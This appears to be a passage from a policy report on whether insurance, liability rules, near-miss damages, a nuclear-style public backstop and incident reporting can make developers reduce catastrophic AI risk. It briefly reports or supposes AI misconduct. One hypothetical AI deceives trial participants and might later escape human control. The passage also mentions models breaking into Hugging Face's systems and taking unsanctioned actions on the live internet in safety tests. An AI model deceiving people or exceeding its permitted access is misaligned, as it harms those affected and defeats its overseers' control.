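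The United States didn't create a backstop for pandemics like the one for terrorism. A 2020 House bill would have done so, but it didn't become law. Governments mostly supported closed businesses directly, and could do so without asking whether those businesses had taken any precautions.

Trout concludes that insurers price a rare disaster competently when they know they are exposed to it, and fail badly when they don't. This gives some hope for AI, because state laws define catastrophic AI risk and a large developer has described it to its shareholders, so no insurer can claim to be unaware of it. But AI has no history comparable to the centuries of epidemics that life insurers could learn from.

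Insurers may also overlook indirect losses, as they did with lockdowns. Suppose a widely used model helps someone carry out an attack, and governments order the developer to switch it off for a month. Thousands of companies that had nothing to do with the attack would lose software they depend on and claim for lost income. An insurer that had excluded AI from its liability policies might still have to pay these claims because it hadn't thought to exclude AI from its business interruption policies.

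### When victims have nobody to sue

Liability insurance gives an insurer a reason to prevent harm only if someone can win a lawsuit over it. The $1 trillion example assumed that the victims would win. If they had only a one in five chance, halving the danger would be worth $10 million a year to the developer, down from $50 million, and $30,000 a year to the insurer.

Proving that the model caused the harm may be the hardest part of a lawsuit. Suppose a terrorist has a 10% chance of making a working virus without AI and a 15% chance with a model's help. The attack succeeds and the victims sue the developer. Of every 15 successful attacks like this one, 10 would have succeeded without the model, so there is a one in three chance that the model made the difference. Courts usually require victims to show that the model more likely than not made the difference, so on these figures they would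 lose.

If the model had raised the terrorist's chance of success from 10% to 25%, it would have made the difference in 15 of every 25 successful attacks, or 60%, and the victims could recover full damages. A developer whose safeguards lowered that chance to 15% would pay nothing and have no legal reason to improve them further. Courts sometimes relax the rule, and in a real case nobody would know the percentages. The terrorist might also have used several models, including one that ran on a private computer and left no records with any company.

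Liability is also harder to establish across national borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from a US developer. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients could probably sue the local company. Whether the US developer owes them anything is unsettled, and an epidemic would raise the same question in dozens of countries at once. Even a small case can be hard to pursue. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT wrongly linked the mayor to a bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead.

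Some harms are too diffuse for any court to address. Trout mentions the decline of local newspapers, which has so many causes that no reader could sue one company over it. AI might weaken people's control over their institutions just as gradually. If an AI system escaped human control altogether, there might be no working court to hear a claim.

Life insurers would have to pay even if nobody could be sued, because they pay when a customer dies, whoever is to blame. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people and half of them had policies averaging $200,000, life insurers would owe $10 billion, more than 30 times the limit of the imaginary developer's policy. They know how to model epidemics, but the developer isn't their customer, so they can't inspect its models or raise its premium. Fire insurers could favor buildings with certified equipment, but life insurers can't protect their customers by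 asking them to avoid a dangerous model, because an epidemic also kills people who never used it.

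## What reforms would make insurers act on catastrophic AI risk?

An insurer that can lose at most $300 million has little reason to pay for preventing a $1 trillion disaster. One reform would require insurers to promise larger payouts. Others would charge developers for near misses, add money from the rest of the industry and the government, or start by collecting the data that insurers lack.

### A special insurer for a few developers

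Trout thinks a badly designed insurance mandate would do little for safety. If a law required thousands of developers and deployers to carry $100 million of general AI liability cover, insurers would compete for these customers and, Trout predicts, mostly wait to learn about the risk from claims. They would also exclude the worst disasters if the law let them.

Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes, with a coverage limit of about $2 billion or more. The policy could not exclude biological weapons or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and the insurer would need a high financial strength rating.

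After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for 6% to 10% of the limit a year, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. AI development could halt if developers can't find the insurance they legally need. Trout wants to avoid that, so the government would have to get a new insurer set up.

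Trout's first choice is a mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, which would return any surplus to them. If developers failed to form one, the government could make ordinary insurers share the risk through a pool called a joint underwriting association. Trout expects a pool to charge more and probably to invest less in prevention, so the threat of one should encourage developers to cooperate.

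A mutual could pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance a year of causing a $2 billion accident, and $20 million a year of research would halve that chance for all of them. A developer that funded the research alone would save an average of only $10 million a year, less than the research costs. A mutual that insured all five would save an average of $50 million a year, so it would have a financial reason to fund the research.

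Trout would not let developers use a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. The captive's managers would answer to the executives whose optimism and hurry the insurance is supposed to correct, and it would have no outside customers who would care about a poor credit rating. Trout also fears that smaller developers might find no insurer if the largest companies insured themselves.

But a developer might not trust a mutual insurer, because its rivals would be part-owners. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from public view because the evidence could speed up other developers, and it would have the same worry about sharing evidence with a mutual. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear utilities have done with their industry's shared bodies. But utilities rarely compete as fiercely as AI developers do. The mutual could hire its own staff and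 keep each member's secrets from the others, but most of the experts already work for the members.

A $2 billion limit is also small compared with the worst disasters. If a developer has a 0.1% chance a year of causing $1 trillion in damage, halving that chance is still worth only $1 million a year to an insurer with a $2 billion limit. The limit would have to reach $40 billion before the insurer would pay for a $20 million safeguard for that developer. Trout responds that companies' precautions probably stop changing much once the possible loss is large enough. That may be true of locks and access controls, which prevent losses of every size, but it seems less likely for a filter that matters only in an epidemic.

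### Can anyone set the price?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one. Trout accepts that this will be hard but replies that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk, as cyber insurers did with login codes.

Weil adds that insurers have never waited for complete data. They covered satellite launches before satellites had any history of losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer coverage, and it can charge more when a developer's models are hard to evaluate. Weil proposes that insurers reassess a developer when it starts a new frontier training run or publicly releases a model's weights.

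Charging every developer the same premium may be a bigger problem than charging the wrong amount. A developer with tens of billions of dollars can afford to pay $160 million for a policy worth $20 million, but a flat premium gives it no reason to adopt safeguards. An insurer that can't judge safeguards could still base premiums on how widely customers use a developer's models. Trout hopes this would restrain developers that release models too quickly and too widely to gain market share.

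### Charging for near misses

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes that when an AI system nearly causes a catastrophe, courts should charge its developer for the catastrophe it risked by awarding punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. A developer bankrupted by a catastrophe can't pay for most of the harm, but a developer whose system nearly caused one is probably still in business.

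In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates some into joining, and several are severely harmed. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. A similar system with a better understanding of its situation might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. The victims' compensation covers only their own injuries, so the court would add a charge for that larger risk.

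The developer in the earlier example has $100 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance a year of causing $1 trillion in damage, so it could never pay $900 billion of that damage. To charge the developer for this shortfall, a court would divide it by the number of near misses expected for each catastrophe.

| Near misses for each catastrophe | Extra charge for each near miss | Could the developer pay? |
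|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $900 million | Yes |
| 100 | $9 billion | Yes |
| 10 | $90 billion | Only with almost everything it owns |
| 1 | $900 billion | No |

With 100 near misses for each catastrophe, the developer has a 10% chance of a near miss each year and expects to pay $900 million a year in extra charges. Adding the $100 million a year it already expected to lose brings its total to $1 billion a year, the same as society's expected loss. If a $200 million safeguard halved the number of near misses as well as the chance of catastrophe, it would cut the developer's expected losses by $500 million a year, compared with only $50 million without the charges.

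Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, acknowledges that this fails for disasters that come without warning, which may include the ones AI safety researchers fear most. If near misses are rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get government approval before they release a model, as drug companies do. The charges could also make near misses harder to find, because a developer facing a $9 billion charge has a strong reason to have its lawyers run the investigation and to put as little as possible in writing.

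The judge would also have to estimate how close a catastrophe came. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they touched no customer data, according to CSIS, so ordinary damages might be small. If a judge decided that one in 1,000 such break-ins would lead to a $1 trillion catastrophe, the extra charge would be $900 million. At one in a million, it would be $900,000, and nobody has a good way to choose between those estimates.

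US constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the people in the drug trial received $5 million in compensation, a court following that guideline could add at most $45 million, or 0.5% of the $9 billion charge. A legislature could try a civil penalty instead, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

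Even if courts allowed near-miss charges, insurers might not pay them, because several states, including California, do not let insurers cover punitive damages. In those states, the charges would give developers a reason to be careful but would change their insurers' incentives little. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, so a legislature might have to choose between near-miss charges and a larger role for insurers.

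### What nuclear insurance pays

The main precedent for insuring industrial catastrophes is nuclear power. In the 1950s, US utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to carry insurance and caps their liability for an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts.

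| Who pays after an accident at one reactor | Most they pay |
|---|---|
| Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each | $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | About $750 million |
| Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

The industry's liability is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. Reactor owners pay their share only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait nearly seven years for the full amount. In return for the cap, the owner of the failed reactor accepts all the liability, so victims don't have to work out whether a supplier was to blame. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defenses.

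Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering the top layer, but for large reactors the Act only sets out a procedure for Congress to approve more compensation. It doesn't specify where the money would come from. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, at more than $90 billion. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest.

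No American nuclear accident has yet used up even the private insurance. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

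One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all the private liability cover for US nuclear plants. Its nuclear engineers inspect the plants, and it adds a surcharge to the premium when they find problems. According to Trout, the engineers' ratings correlate with the NRC's own reports and with the industry's largely private safety index. This suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in safety, though it doesn't show how many accidents the engineers prevented.

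The pool's pricing record is mixed. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers assumed one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a 1975 government study had estimated one per 20,000. When the NRC reviewed actual events in 1992, the insurers' figure proved closer. But at that rate, today's 95 reactors would have a core-damage accident about every four years, and no US commercial reactor has had one since Three Mile Island. Insurers also charge more when they are uncertain, so their high estimate may partly reflect caution rather than foresight.

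These precedents only partly fit Trout's plan. Nuclear operators own a mutual, but the NRC-required insurance it provides pays to clean up the operator's own site, not to compensate neighbors. The liability pool, American Nuclear Insurers, calls itself a voluntary association and dates its founding to 1956, a year before the Act, though Trout presents it as an example of the government forcing insurers to offer cover.

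The pool also suggests that a $2 billion policy for AI would be ambitious. Private insurers now cover each nuclear site for $500 million, which Trout says is not much more, after inflation, than in 1957. A site with one reactor pays an average of $1.1 million a year for this cover, or about 0.2% of the limit. At the 6% to 10% of the limit that Trout's contacts mentioned, the same amount of AI cover would cost $30 million to $50 million.

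### Would a public backstop work for AI?

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI but wait for better data before starting it. A developer's own insurance might cover the first $500 million, and the industry might jointly cover the next few tens of billions, which Weil calls shared residual liability. If five developers split a $20 billion layer equally, each would owe $4 billion after an accident at any of them. If each company had a 1% chance of such an accident each year, a developer would pay an average of $160 million a year for its rivals' accidents, so it would have good reason to care how they test their models. But in a $1 trillion disaster, the two layers together would cover about 2% of the damage.

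CSIS itself makes the best argument against copying the nuclear scheme. A single agency oversees fewer than a hundred US reactors at known sites, and a reactor failure is obvious. AI models, by contrast, run inside millions of business processes with no shared regulator. A law limited to a handful of developers would avoid much of this problem, since the government can easily find them, but it would still have to define what triggers a payout. Merck and its insurers fought over whether a 2017 cyberattack that caused $1.4 billion of losses counted as an act of war. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be, and which official decides.

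A backstop can also create moral hazard, and critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap a subsidy. Weil thinks the cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, and opposes it for AI. CSIS argues that if AI proves easy to insure, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never be used. But a developer that expects a rescue may take more risks for years before anyone needs one.

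Trout and colleagues reply that companies already expect a rescue, because no government can credibly promise to withhold help after a disaster. A government that commits to a rescue in advance can at least ask for something in return, such as premiums or security requirements. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons, which no private evaluator could produce. The argument is fair, provided the government collects the premiums. The paper reports that the nuclear scheme, unlike the terrorism backstop, has earned the government a modest profit.

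Investors could supply some of the money through catastrophe bonds. They would put up $500 million, say, and collect high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified AI disaster happened. The price of the bonds might reflect what investors think of the risk. But investors know far less about a developer's models than the developer does, so somebody would still have to evaluate the models first. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in cyber insurance.

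### Reporting incidents first

Schwarcz and Wolff would start with mandatory reporting rather than greater liability. Reports of risks, incidents and safeguards would help regulators even if insurers never acted on them, and could also strengthen the insurance market.

CSIS proposes two systems for reporting AI failures. Companies would report ordinary failures voluntarily to a database at NIST, modeled on one that NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA tens of thousands of reports a year because it removes their names and reporting gives them some protection from penalties. A separate law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure and would keep those reports out of lawsuits, removing one of the main reasons lawyers give for writing nothing down.

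CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws, since news that a chatbot invented a medical code doesn't help an attacker. This is true of everyday mistakes, but a detailed report on how someone got a model to explain how to build a weapon could help an attacker. The government would have to keep that report secret even from most insurers.

An insurer also can't work out how often incidents happen from a list of them. If hospitals report 40 dangerous answers, the insurer needs to know whether their agents handled 10,000 messages or 10 million. The UK AI Security Institute gave both numbers in August, when it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An insurer can use that 8% rate, although customers use models differently from testers.

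Even if no catastrophe has happened yet, reports could record the break-ins, evasions and failed safeguards that might precede one, though they couldn't show how often catastrophes happen. A judge would need the same information to set Weil's near-miss charges. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators will struggle as much as insurers to decide which safeguards to require, but they argue that both will do worse without data.

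### Would insurance displace regulation?

Compulsory insurance could give insurers a reason to lobby for weaker liability laws, since they save money when their customers owe less. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. Trout also cites a study that found surprisingly little sign that insurers influenced the laws that limited injury lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary insurers, but less so about a mutual owned by AI developers, which would be lobbying on behalf of the companies it is supposed to restrain.

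Legislators might also decide that insurers are handling the problem and never build a capable regulator. Trout takes this danger seriously but points out that insurers sometimes test a precaution and then press the government to require it, as they did with airbags. In nuclear power, a more relevant case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects reactors alongside the insurers, so compulsory insurance doesn't have to replace a regulator. Whether it would in AI depends partly on whether the insurance requirement or the regulator comes first.

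### What legislatures have done

Of these reforms, only incident reporting had clearly become law by December 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting requirements for frontier developers, although New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

None of those three states requires developers to insure against catastrophes, and the FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July, relies on licensed auditors instead. Near-miss damages and a federal backstop for AI are still proposals from scholars, think tanks and the insurance industry. In March, China issued measures to speed up AI adoption through insurance, which call for a national reserve system.

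Weil argues that Congress could add compulsory insurance to the FRONTIER Act with a single amendment. The amendment would still have to set the coverage limit, name the disasters that insurers must cover and specify whether a developer can use its own captive insurer. If Trout is right, a mandate that got those details wrong would barely reduce catastrophic risk.
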